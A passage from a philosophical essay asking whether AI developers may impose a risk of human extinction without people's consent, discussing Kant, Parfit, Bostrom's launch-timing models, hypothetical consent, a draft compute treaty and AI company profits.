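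Kant also expected republics to avoid war because the citizens who decide are the ones who fight and pay. The same reasoning suggests that voters would be somewhat careful about AI, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. But they might also expect to gain from beating a rival, while people in other countries would face the danger without sharing the gain. Even if every American voted on whether to take the risk, the other 96% or so of the world's population would have no vote.

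### Foreigners without a vote

In the passage on war, Kant says nothing about foreigners' consent. What he calls cosmopolitan right lets people visit other countries and offer to trade, and it entitles the shipwrecked to shelter, but it gives no one a say in what another state does.

His remarks on colonies help the farmer more. By the 1790s Kant held that Europeans could settle land that shepherds or hunters depended on only if those people agreed to it in an informed and uncoerced contract (6:354), even if the land looked empty. A lawful government at home gave the settlers no authority over people who had no part in it. Similarly, a vote in the US Congress could authorise a gamble on behalf of Americans, but not on behalf of a farmer in another country.

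States could in principle decide together. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced that it and China had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement may well make everyone safer, since rivals who warn each other about accidents are less likely to panic. But a dialogue doesn't bind either side, and the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's population.

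A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
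| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 advanced H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries that refused to cooperate could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt work on superintelligence if it had to. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

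Unlike the accord and the dialogue, the treaty would bind its members and aim at worldwide participation. But the Executive Council running it would begin with just the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries matter most and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to agree. These are sensible practical reasons, but they don't explain why two governments may make rules for everyone else. On Kant's view, a rule that two powerful parties impose on the rest is still not omnilateral.

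The objection has less force while the council only keeps the limits in place. Kant thinks a state may use force to stop someone from wrongly interfering with another person's freedom, which he calls hindering a hindrance to freedom. A council that stops a dangerous training run protects the farmer even if she never voted for it, although she may also miss out on some useful inventions. Raising the limits would be harder for the two governments to justify, because they would then be exposing her to danger on their own authority. The treaty would need to give other countries a say at that point, if not earlier.

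### Waiting for an authority that does not exist

Since no institution represents everyone on Earth, critics can say that the view forbids every risk that crosses a border. Airliners and coal-fired power stations endanger foreigners too, and treaties cover only some of these risks. So the view again needs a threshold below which a risk is allowed without a shared authority's approval, and states have no common legislature to set one. Its defenders can at least say that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is far above that threshold.

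With that limit, the view implies that developers and states must not impose a serious risk of extinction until an authority exists that could approve it. In practice this may be as strict as giving the farmer a veto. But people could overcome this restriction, unlike the veto, by building institutions. Kant thinks they have a duty to do so, because states without common laws are in the same lawless condition as individuals without a state.

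Kant rejected a single state ruling all of humanity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ideal was a republic of separate states with power to enforce its decisions (8:357). But he expected rulers to refuse to give up their sovereignty, so he recommended as a substitute a voluntary league that members could leave when they liked. The Doctrine of Right also describes a union that its members can dissolve (6:351). Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think Kant finally settled on the republic of states, while Luigi Caranti thinks he preferred the league.

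A league that members can leave is a weak protection against AI. If a state quits a league against war, its neighbours can still arm themselves or negotiate, but if it quits an AI treaty, one training run might be enough to kill everyone. Kant worried that a universal state would absorb the separate ones, but an authority over very large training runs wouldn't need to run schools or collect taxes. Someone could share his worry and still support giving an international body enforcement power over these runs alone.

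A proper authority might also approve a reckless gamble, and Kant gives citizens little protection against this. They may criticise the law in print, a freedom he thought essential, but the sovereign decides whether a law passes the test of the original contract, and the people have no right to rebel.

One could reply that no people could possibly agree to gamble with its own existence, so a law permitting this would be unjust whoever passed it. Kant rejected a similar argument by the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria, who said that the death penalty was illegitimate because nobody would give the state power over their life in a social contract. Kant answered that reason in each of us wills a general law for punishing murderers, even if the murderer doesn't will his own punishment. This answer depends on guilt, so it doesn't apply to the farmer, who hasn't committed any crime. But a people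 threatened by an approaching asteroid could rationally agree to a dangerous way of deflecting it. Whether a people could agree to the AI gamble therefore depends on what it is for and whether there is a safer way, and Kant leaves that judgement to the public authority, which may itself be reckless.

Kant makes one exception to the duty to obey the sovereign, which holds only "in whatever does not conflict with inner morality" (6:371). He doesn't say exactly what the exception covers, but it presumably leaves an engineer free to refuse to build a system that his government has approved. A licence would show that the developer isn't deciding on the farmer's behalf without authority, but he would still have to ask whether he was treating her as an end by using it.

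## Does everyone have good enough reason to accept the gamble?

Under Parfit's principle, it matters whether the farmer has good enough reason to accept the gamble, and that depends largely on how much she could gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case that people could gain enough. In much of his earlier work he warned about human extinction, but here he argues that even a high risk of it may be worth taking, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die each day, and a superintelligence that did what its makers intended might prevent most of those deaths.

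Bostrom counts only people who already exist, leaving future generations for later work, and asks mainly how long and how well existing people can expect to live. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy, and he doesn't claim that anyone has consented. Using his figures to judge what people could rationally agree to therefore goes beyond his own argument.

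### How the limit comes to 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without it, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. If it goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone who kept that risk forever would live another 1,400 years on average, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

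Let *x* be the probability that it goes wrong. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years, so Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved hard to reverse, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%, still more than three times the one-in-ten risk that some insiders fear.

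His general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

*m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying before the launch, *m*₁ is her yearly risk after a successful one, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are weights for how good her life is before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* lives 1/*m* years on average, so she can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years without the launch and (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ with it. The condition holds when the second figure is larger. If success added 20 years and also made life twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

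Under the formula, a person who gains nothing should accept no risk. If the new medicine never reaches the farmer and her life gets no better, *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and *q*₁ equals *q*₀, so her limit is zero.

### Launching now or waiting

Few people propose never building a superintelligence, so Bostrom's models of delay matter more in practice. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, life expectancy is highest when the launch happens after

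*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting pays as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime.

Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone falls by a tenth each year, and success brings the 1,400 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch is a little over nine years from now. If it starts at 20%, the best time is eight months from now. In both cases the risk at launch is still about 19%. If it starts at 10%, the best time is today.

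Some people care less about benefits the further off they are. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait in the 20% case from eight months to more than two and a half years, because the extra centuries count for much less. But if life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom also separates the time it takes to build the system from any pause before releasing it. He expects researchers to learn fastest when they first have the finished system to study, and more slowly after that. On many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving priority to people who are badly off usually makes the best release date earlier, because the sick and the old can't wait long and the poor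 have less to lose.

These models probably exaggerate the harm of a short delay. To give people an average of 40 years at a constant risk, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5% of them die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of eight billion people a year. The actual rate is lower because most people's risk is low now and rises later. So roughly 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, compared with 22% on Bostrom's assumption.

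The assumed death rate can change the answer. Suppose a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life, and compare launching today at a 10% risk of catastrophe with launching in ten years at a 2% risk. Launching today gives 1,260 years on average. Waiting gives about 1,080 years at Bostrom's death rate but about 1,270 at the more realistic one, which makes the two options almost equal.

### The young and the old

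A gamble can raise average life expectancy while lowering some people's. Suppose, for illustration, that Rosa has 60 years left, Luis has 8, and success would add 20 years to each life. Launching improves Rosa's life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 80 > 60, which requires a risk *x* below 25%. For Luis the condition is (1 − *x*) × 28 > 8, which allows a risk of up to about 71%.

Now suppose a developer can launch today at a 10% risk or wait ten years while safety research cuts the risk to 2%.

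| Expected years left | Rosa | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 60 | 8 |
| Launch today at 10% risk | 72 | 25.2 |
| Launch in ten years at 2% risk | 78.6 | 8 |

Rosa gains by waiting, because she will almost certainly live to see the safer launch. Luis gains nothing from a launch that comes two years after his death. (The table assumes that both would otherwise live exactly as long as expected. If each instead faces a constant yearly risk of dying, waiting gives Rosa 75.6 years and Luis 13.6, and they still disagree.)

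Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He also worries that the people who decide will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group of decision-makers will find its own reasons to wait. Scher and colleagues say their proposed treaty might delay superintelligence for decades, and concede that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits.

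Luis doesn't obviously deserve priority over Rosa. He has fewer years left, but he has already had many more than she has. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup, which is full at about seventy. If so, Rosa has much more to lose, and the best date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue the years after seventy only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that Luis's years matter to him, but it doesn't show that they matter more than Rosa's.

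If Rosa and Luis care only about themselves, then, no launch date suits them both.

### How Parfit's principle removes the conflict

Parfit treats consent as an attitude, which *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* explains as being willing to allow the act if you had power over the other person's choice. So we can imagine giving the decision to Luis, and then to Rosa, and ask what each would have sufficient reason to allow, even if another option would be better for that person.

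If we wait, Luis loses 17.2 expected years and Rosa gains 6.6. When there are three people like Rosa for every one like Luis, waiting produces more years overall. On Parfit's theory, Luis could then rationally choose to wait for the others' sake, much as you could rationally give up your leg to save Black's life. Rosa could hardly rationally choose to launch today if Luis is a stranger to her, because that would be worse both for her and overall. So waiting is the only one of the two options that everyone could rationally accept. With two people like Rosa for every one like Luis, launching today produces more years overall, and Rosa would have to accept the loss instead.

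Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, makes a related point about Kant's formula of universal law. He thinks it should appeal to what *all* of us could rationally will, not to what *each* of us could. Rosa and Luis can each rationally want a date that suits them, but they may then want different dates. It is also rational to accept a common arrangement that sometimes goes against you. Parfit observes that most of us would vote to make everyone, including ourselves, pay taxes.

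So the Consent Principle tends to give the same result as expected value. If everyone could rationally accept whatever is impartially best, and the impartially best option is the one with the highest expected value, then everyone could rationally accept that option. This is consistent with Parfit's own view. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he argued that Kantian and contractualist reasoning both support the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences.

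Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that we don't always have sufficient reason to do what rule consequentialism requires, where the right rules are those with the highest expected value. If he is right, Rosa may not have sufficient reason to go along with launching even if the calculation favours it. People are most likely to lack sufficient reason when they would have to give up a great deal for small gains to many others, since the calculation can add those gains together without limit.

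The best rule may also differ from the best single act. Suppose one careful developer correctly calculates that launching has a higher expected value than waiting. A rule that let every developer launch based on his own calculation would also permit careless and overconfident developers to launch, and just one of them could kill everyone. People could have reason to accept the careful developer's launch and still have decisive reason to reject the rule.

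The agreement with expected value doesn't show that Bostrom's figures are right either, because they leave out future generations, who may count from an impartial point of view. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best, in theory, if they reduce the risk of extinction and we count future generations. Parfit's principle settles the dispute between Rosa and Luis by appealing to impartial reasons. If those reasons include the people who might live after us, they could favour waiting longer than either Rosa or Luis would like.

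### Cautious people

In his first models, Bostrom assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable. He admits that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. To allow for this, he uses a standard utility function in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. He sets the level of risk aversion at 0.26, based on studies of how people value their health.

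Applied to the simple model, this lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%, or from 33% to about 26% if success adds just 20 years. It would make people reject the coin flip but still accept a 10% chance of death for either prize.

Rosa may be more cautious than the people in those studies, and it's hard to call that irrational. But the Consent Principle requires only that she *could* rationally accept the risk. Her caution may give her sufficient reason to refuse even if a bolder person in her position could rationally accept. So caution is a better objection to the expected-value verdict than to Parfit's test. It would defeat both only if the danger were so great that any reasonable person would have to refuse.

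### Children and shared projects

Suppose Luis is Rosa's grandfather and cares about her years as much as his own. He would still prefer to launch today, because he gains 17.2 years and she loses only 6.6. If he had three grandchildren like her, he would prefer to wait. But if Rosa cared about Luis's years as much as her own, she would want to launch today instead of waiting. Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, which seems fair as far as years of life go.

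However, it treats extinction as many separate deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the two dangers affect people's behaviour, points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. If Luis dies at the end of his eight years, Rosa can keep his orchard and teach his songs to her children. If AI kills everyone, he loses both his last eight years and what he hoped to leave behind.

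Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't capture this difference. He notes that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of people who die, so a launch that was certain to kill one person in ten would give the same life expectancy as one with a 10% chance of killing everybody. Both are horrifying, but the survivors of the first could carry on families, languages and unfinished work. Someone who cares about those things has a further reason to refuse the second, and this reason counts on Parfit's theory too, because it is a reason to care about something worthwhile.

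Some shared projects don't favour delay. A community whose language has only a few elderly speakers might gain a great deal if those speakers lived another 20 years. But the community could also record the language now, without risking anyone's life. For most projects that people hope will outlive them, extinction is a much graver threat than their own deaths.

### When nobody knows the odds

If success brought 1,400 years, the dispute about probabilities would hardly matter to someone who cared only about her own life expectancy, since few forecasters put the risk anywhere near 97%. If success adds 20 years, the dispute matters a great deal, because Rosa's limit is then 25%. The median respondent in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, conducted in February 2026, also put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100 at 25%. A commenter on the survey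 warned that the group was heavily selected for shared views. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, which is for extinction alone, the same gamble would look easily worthwhile.

The best date also depends on how fast the risk falls while we wait, which is even less certain. Bostrom considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass nine times in ten, and one with a 20% chance would pass eight times in ten. He concludes that the tests could identify "clearly terrible" systems but usually couldn't tell these two apart. Yet in his own model, if the risk halves each year, the best wait is about 19 months from a starting risk of 10% and about two and a half years from 20%.

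If rational consent depends on the evidence available now, Rosa could reasonably accept the gamble based on the lower estimates of the risk or refuse it based on the higher ones. A developer who calls the gamble acceptable to everyone would have to show that it is acceptable even to someone who takes the higher estimates seriously, or explain why she is wrong to take them seriously.

### Häggström's reply that most people would refuse

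Häggström thinks that Bostrom's results depend on an odd picture of what people want. If the average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, Häggström expects that she would reject 95%, 20% and even 1%, and would think the question crazy. He is 58, so on self-interest alone he should be more willing to gamble than Rosa, but he also cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation leaves that concern out.

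Häggström's claim is a guess, since he cites no survey. If he is right, caution about their own lives is a poor explanation for people's refusals. Someone who maximises expected utility, cares only about her own life and refuses a 1% risk must value the longer life at most about 1% more than the life she has. It's more likely that she doesn't believe she would get the longer life, doesn't want to live that long, or cares about what would happen to everyone else.

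A defender of Bostrom could say that such people misunderstand their own interests. Perhaps they imagine being frail for centuries, when the offer is to be healthy. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls it a kind of paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to taking a 95% risk of killing everyone in order to give people long lives.

His criticism is strong against anyone who claims that people *would* agree if asked, but it doesn't refute Parfit, who asks only whether they have sufficient reason to agree. But if people refuse because they fear for their children or want humanity to continue, they are responding to the kind of fact that Parfit thinks gives us reasons. Their refusals would then be evidence that Bostrom has left something out.

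### What would settle it

The size of the benefit is partly a medical question. Trials could show whether drugs designed with AI slow ageing, and whether slowing it requires a superintelligence. If we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without a superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years for the AI risk to become minimal, since most of us could expect to be alive then. A trial in rich countries wouldn't be enough for the farmer, who would also need to know whether the treatment would reach her.

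How fast the danger falls is harder to measure, because it can't be estimated from past extinctions. But developers could publish predictions of how often each new model will exceed its authorised limits, and outsiders could check them. Repeated failures would be a reason to distrust any promise that ten more years will cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Evidence for such a promise would be weaker even if the predictions kept succeeding, since a superintelligence might fail in ways that earlier models didn't.

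A good survey could test Häggström's guess. It would first explain what is known about the risk and the benefits, then ask people for the highest risk they would accept for 20 more healthy years, and for 1,400. It should ask this once about a risk to themselves alone and once about a risk to everyone, because the difference would show how much they care about what extinction would destroy besides their own lives. It would have to include the old, the sick and people outside rich countries. It would also have to explain a good deal, since only about a quarter of the 300 people surveyed in Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* named AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century.

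If informed people of every age accepted a one-in-ten risk for a realistic benefit, Häggström's objection would be much weaker. If they understood the offer and still refused, a developer could still insist that they had sufficient reason to accept it, but would have to say what they had overlooked.

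## Can consent that nobody gave permit anything?

Suppose a careful survey finds that informed people of every age and country would take the gamble. Nobody asked the farmer, but a developer is confident she would have agreed too. He says he has her hypothetical consent, and that this permits him to go ahead.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to this kind of reasoning in the 1970s. He was responding to John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract isn't just "a pale form of an actual contract; it is no contract at all" (quoted in Stark 2000, *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*). Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday if someone had offered, but on Tuesday you find out that it is valuable.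 A buyer can't then insist on having it for $100 because you would have agreed to that on Monday.

Dworkin allowed that the reasons you would have had for agreeing may also be reasons for the act. But he thought the imagined agreement adds nothing to those reasons, and Parfit's critics make the same complaint about rational consent. Dworkin treated an unconscious patient differently. He thought that a patient who would have agreed to an operation at the time it took place loses nothing by not being consulted.

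### What Stark and Enoch defend

The philosopher Stark accepts part of Dworkin's objection. Someone you hire to weed your garden for $25 can make you pay, but someone who weeds it without asking can't, even if you would have agreed to that price. She concludes that justifying coercion by appeal to consent requires actual consent.

But she thinks hypothetical consent can still justify *principles*. People disagree deeply about morality, so it makes sense to look for rules that idealised people, rational and well informed, would all choose. On her account such a rule is legitimate, but its legitimacy doesn't by itself oblige anyone to obey it or entitle a state to enforce it. For example, an American can regard Canada's government as legitimate without normally having to obey it.

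Stark isn't writing about AI, but a developer might borrow her point that most moral principles bind us without our actual consent. The principle against harming people, for example, applies even to someone who never agreed to it. A developer could claim that everyone would choose a principle allowing him to take his gamble, and that this principle needs no actual agreement either. But people choosing a general rule about surgery would surely require surgeons to ask for consent, and it's hard to see why they would choose a laxer rule for a risk to everyone's life. They might accept a vote instead of giving each person a veto, but they probably wouldn't let each developer decide.

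Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes take the place of actual consent. His main example is an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. If she were awake, she might agree because she fears death, for her family's sake, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor needs to know only that she would agree, not why, so her hypothetical consent isn't redundant. Enoch suspects that this argument works less well when we ask what someone would accept *if she were rational*, because we may then be asking directly about her reasons. It therefore gives little help to Parfit, whose principle is already about reasons.

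Enoch then compares two other unconscious patients who would both refuse the transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist, who would refuse on religious grounds, and the other is a man terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic. Her faith is part of who she is, whereas he may see his fear as something to overcome.

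He uses such cases to separate two things that consent can protect. One is a person's ability to live by the commitments she identifies with, which he calls nonalienation. The other is sovereignty, or having the final say over certain matters. He illustrates sovereignty with his daughter, who sometimes won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it is his dinner, so she should pass the salt if he insists.

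Knowing what someone would have wanted can help us respect her commitments, but it can't replace her final say. Enoch thinks sovereignty is also very important in politics, since a dictatorship whose policies suited everyone's deepest values would still be a dictatorship. By the same reasoning, a developer who knew the farmer's values perfectly and built only what those values supported would still be deciding for her. Unlike the salt on her dinner, the future of AI isn't hers alone to decide, but that doesn't entitle the developer to decide it.

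### Bostrom's heart patient

Bostrom proposes his comparison with risky surgery in place of one with Russian roulette. His patient has severe heart disease and can expect to live only several more months. A bypass operation might kill her at once or give her many more years. He says that whether she should have it depends on factors such as her tolerance for risk, how much better her life would be and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

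This comparison may be fair for judging whether the gamble is worth taking, but Bostrom's patient is awake and decides for herself, so it doesn't show that anyone may decide for her. To defend going ahead without asking, a developer would have to compare humanity to an unconscious patient. Four things make it acceptable to presume an unconscious patient's consent, and they mostly don't apply to AI.

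The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists emergencies as a recognised exception to informed consent, but only where the patient's wishes are unknown. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient what she wants, but most people exposed to the risk from AI can say whether they consent, and parents can speak for those who are too young.

She would also die if the doctor waited for her to wake up. Delaying AI may lead to deaths too. But a developer can ask people while he is still building the system, so asking needn't cause much delay, and in Bostrom's own models the best choice is often to wait months or years anyway. Researchers do sometimes test emergency treatments on patients who can't consent in time, since many doctors believe that emergency medicine couldn't progress otherwise. But the encyclopedia suggests that they still owe the patient an explanation afterwards, which a developer couldn't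 give anyone if he caused human extinction.

The doctor treats the unconscious patient for her own sake, and may not cut her open to help someone else. A developer may sincerely hope to help everyone, but the people who bear the risks won't necessarily get the benefits. If the new cures never reach the farmer, the developer is endangering her to help others.

Finally, the doctor has no reason to think the patient would refuse. If he found a card in her wallet refusing blood, he could no longer presume her consent. Many people have refused AI developers just as clearly. Häggström calls the case for speeding ahead in present circumstances "abhorrent", and the signatories of the October 2025 statement opposed building superintelligence without public support.

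Someone who refuses because she wants humanity to continue is more like the Christian Scientist than the man who fears needles. A developer might dismiss other refusals as being like his fear, perhaps because they come from watching films about killer robots. But on Enoch's view, even his refusal counts for something while he is awake.

### Patients who are awake

Suppose a surgeon knows her patient well and is sure that he would agree to a bypass. He is awake and competent, but instead of asking him, she puts a sedative in his tea and operates. She is right that he would have agreed, and the operation succeeds. She still wronged him, because she could have asked, though it would have been worse if he would have refused. As Stark points out, a patient has surgery voluntarily only if he is willing, whatever reasons he has to want it.

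A patient who is wrong about the facts still has the right to refuse treatment. The encyclopedia describes a competent man who turns down a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding that there is no time to clear up. Medical practice still forbids doctors to strap him to the bed. So a developer who thinks the public misunderstands AI has reason to explain it better, but can't ignore the public's refusal.

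Unlike a surgeon with separate patients, an AI developer can't exempt the people who refuse the risk. The developer is more like a surgeon visiting a town where everyone has the same slow, fatal heart disease, which she can treat only by putting a drug in the reservoir. The drug will probably cure the whole town, but it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. If one refusal is enough to stop her, she will probably never treat anybody, and the people who wanted the drug will die of the disease.

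That would be a real loss for them, but wanting a treatment doesn't always give someone a right to it. According to the encyclopedia, a patient who refuses to wait his turn for an organ has no right to the next one, however autonomously he demands it. Likewise, wanting the drug doesn't give the townspeople a right to it when it could kill their neighbours.

This doesn't mean that the surgeon needs everyone's signature. Governments change traffic rules that affect large numbers of deaths without asking each citizen. But the surgeon isn't the government. She can call a town meeting, and the surer she is that everyone would agree, the less excuse she has for not calling one. According to the encyclopedia, the need for robust consent tends to grow with the risk and controversy of an intervention, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. All four factors apply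 to a developer who acts alone.

### Kant on inoculation

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:424), Kant asks whether someone may have himself inoculated against smallpox, which then meant that a doctor put infected matter from a sick person into a healthy one. The patient risks his life to preserve it. Kant thinks he is in a more doubtful position than a sailor, who at least "does not arouse the storm to which he entrusts himself" (translation quoted in Schulting 2025).

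Kant raises the question after discussing suicide but doesn't answer it. When a count and a doctor later wrote to him about it, he drafted a reply but never finished it. Ramsauer (2026), in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, reads such questions as examples of moral difficulties, which we can start to overcome by understanding where they come from.

This difficulty comes from a duty to oneself. Bostrom's heart patient faces much the same choice as the person considering inoculation. If it is wrong for her to choose the operation, her actual consent wouldn't make the operation permissible, and hypothetical consent can hardly permit more than actual consent does. If her choice is permissible, that shows only that she may take the risk for herself.

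The case changes when someone else decides whether a person is inoculated. Parents who have a baby inoculated have standing as guardians of a child who can't choose. A doctor who inoculates a sleeping neighbour has no such standing, even if this improves the neighbour's chances of survival. And because inoculated people could infect others, someone who chose inoculation for himself might endanger people who hadn't chosen it. A developer who accepts the risk from AI for himself does the same on a much larger scale, because he exposes everyone else to it. He also creates the danger, unlike Kant's sailor, who doesn't cause the storm.

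### Substitute, evidence or minimum condition

Hypothetical consent can be used in at least three ways. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient uses it as a *substitute for permission*. It can also be *evidence*, because if informed people would agree to something, they probably have good reasons to. Or it can be a *minimum condition*, so that an act is wrong if informed people would refuse it, but the fact that they would agree isn't enough to permit it without proper authority.

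A developer who goes ahead without asking people needs their imagined consent to replace permission if he wants to claim that he has respected their choices. Kleingeld's and O'Neill's tests rule this out, since imagined consent is neither real agreement nor a real chance to refuse. Critics who see a release as an experiment and rely on the Nuremberg Code won't accept imagined consent either.

A developer can argue that he uses nobody, or that he cares about the people he uses, without relying on hypothetical consent. But if he also claims to treat the farmer as an end, the answer she would give if he asked for her consent is evidence about whether he does.

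A refusal doesn't by itself show that an act fails Parfit's principle, but if nearly everyone who understood the gamble would refuse it, that would be strong evidence that they have decisive reasons to refuse.

Defenders of a shared public authority need a minimum condition for what it may approve. Kant's original contract rules out laws to which a people *could* not possibly agree, and a stricter version might rule out any gamble that informed people *would* refuse. Under either version, a proposal that meets the condition still needs approval from someone with authority. Stark's account of legitimate rules works similarly.

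For AI, the minimum condition seems the most defensible of the three. It gives people's hypothetical refusal more weight than their hypothetical agreement, which fits the medical cases. A developer who goes ahead with the gamble without asking people takes the decision away from them, even if they would agree once informed. If they would refuse, the developer also acts against what they want.

### Whether the farmer still has a complaint

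Part of this dispute is about facts, such as whether informed people would agree. A developer might also show that he had no time to ask, perhaps because a rival was days away from launching something much worse. That would make his case more like the unconscious patient's. But developers already talk about such a race, and if they can foresee an emergency, they can ask people about it in advance, as surgeons do when they ask patients before an operation what to do if something goes wrong.

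The rest of the dispute depends on whether the farmer has a complaint even if everything turns out well. Suppose the AI is safe, its medicine cures her, and she truthfully says she would have agreed if the developer had asked. If consent matters here only because it protects people's deeper commitments, the developer has probably done her no wrong. But if she was entitled to a say in whether to take the risk, he has wronged her, though she may well forgive him.

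Enoch mentions Pallikkathayil's case of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. His willingness to lend it doesn't remove his complaint. A survey could test whether people who would accept a one-in-ten risk to their lives if asked would also resent having it imposed on them without being asked.

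## Does it matter that a few profit while everyone bears the risk?

Someone who would have accepted the gamble might still resent strangers getting rich by taking it with her life. Véliz compared AI executives to the bankers of 2008, who angered people partly because they kept the gains while others covered the losses.

### Who owns the gains

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. By 31 October its sales were running at $81 billion a year.

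OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Unnamed sources put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said publicly that annualised revenue was close to that at the end of September. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and it has put off selling shares to the public until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

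Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI's was $10.9 billion, according to press reports. So the people getting rich are the shareholders. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and their combined paper gain was about $260 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote. Anthropic's seven founders each hold stock and options worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and jointly control 50.1% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

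Some of this money will probably go to charity. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the company, though later funding rounds have presumably diluted that stake. But the founders and the foundation will choose who receives the money.

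The public gains too. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion others therefore use it for free, and share prices don't measure whatever help they get. Patients may gain even more, since Anthropic told investors that AI could bring leaps in curing diseases, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But a farmer who has never been online has so far received neither money nor free help.

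### Sharing the developer's end

On one reading of Kant's remarks about the false promise, we use a person merely as a means if she cannot share the end we pursue in using her. Two people share an end if both are trying to bring it about, or have chosen to try. Sharing an end is different from sharing the proceeds. A volunteer in a charity shop shares the shop's end but earns nothing, and an investor can own Anthropic stock without caring about the company's mission.

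A developer has an immediate end, such as revenue or a lead over a rival, and perhaps an ultimate end that almost anyone can share, such as curing disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a test based only on the *proximate* end, meaning what the agent aims to bring about directly by using the person.

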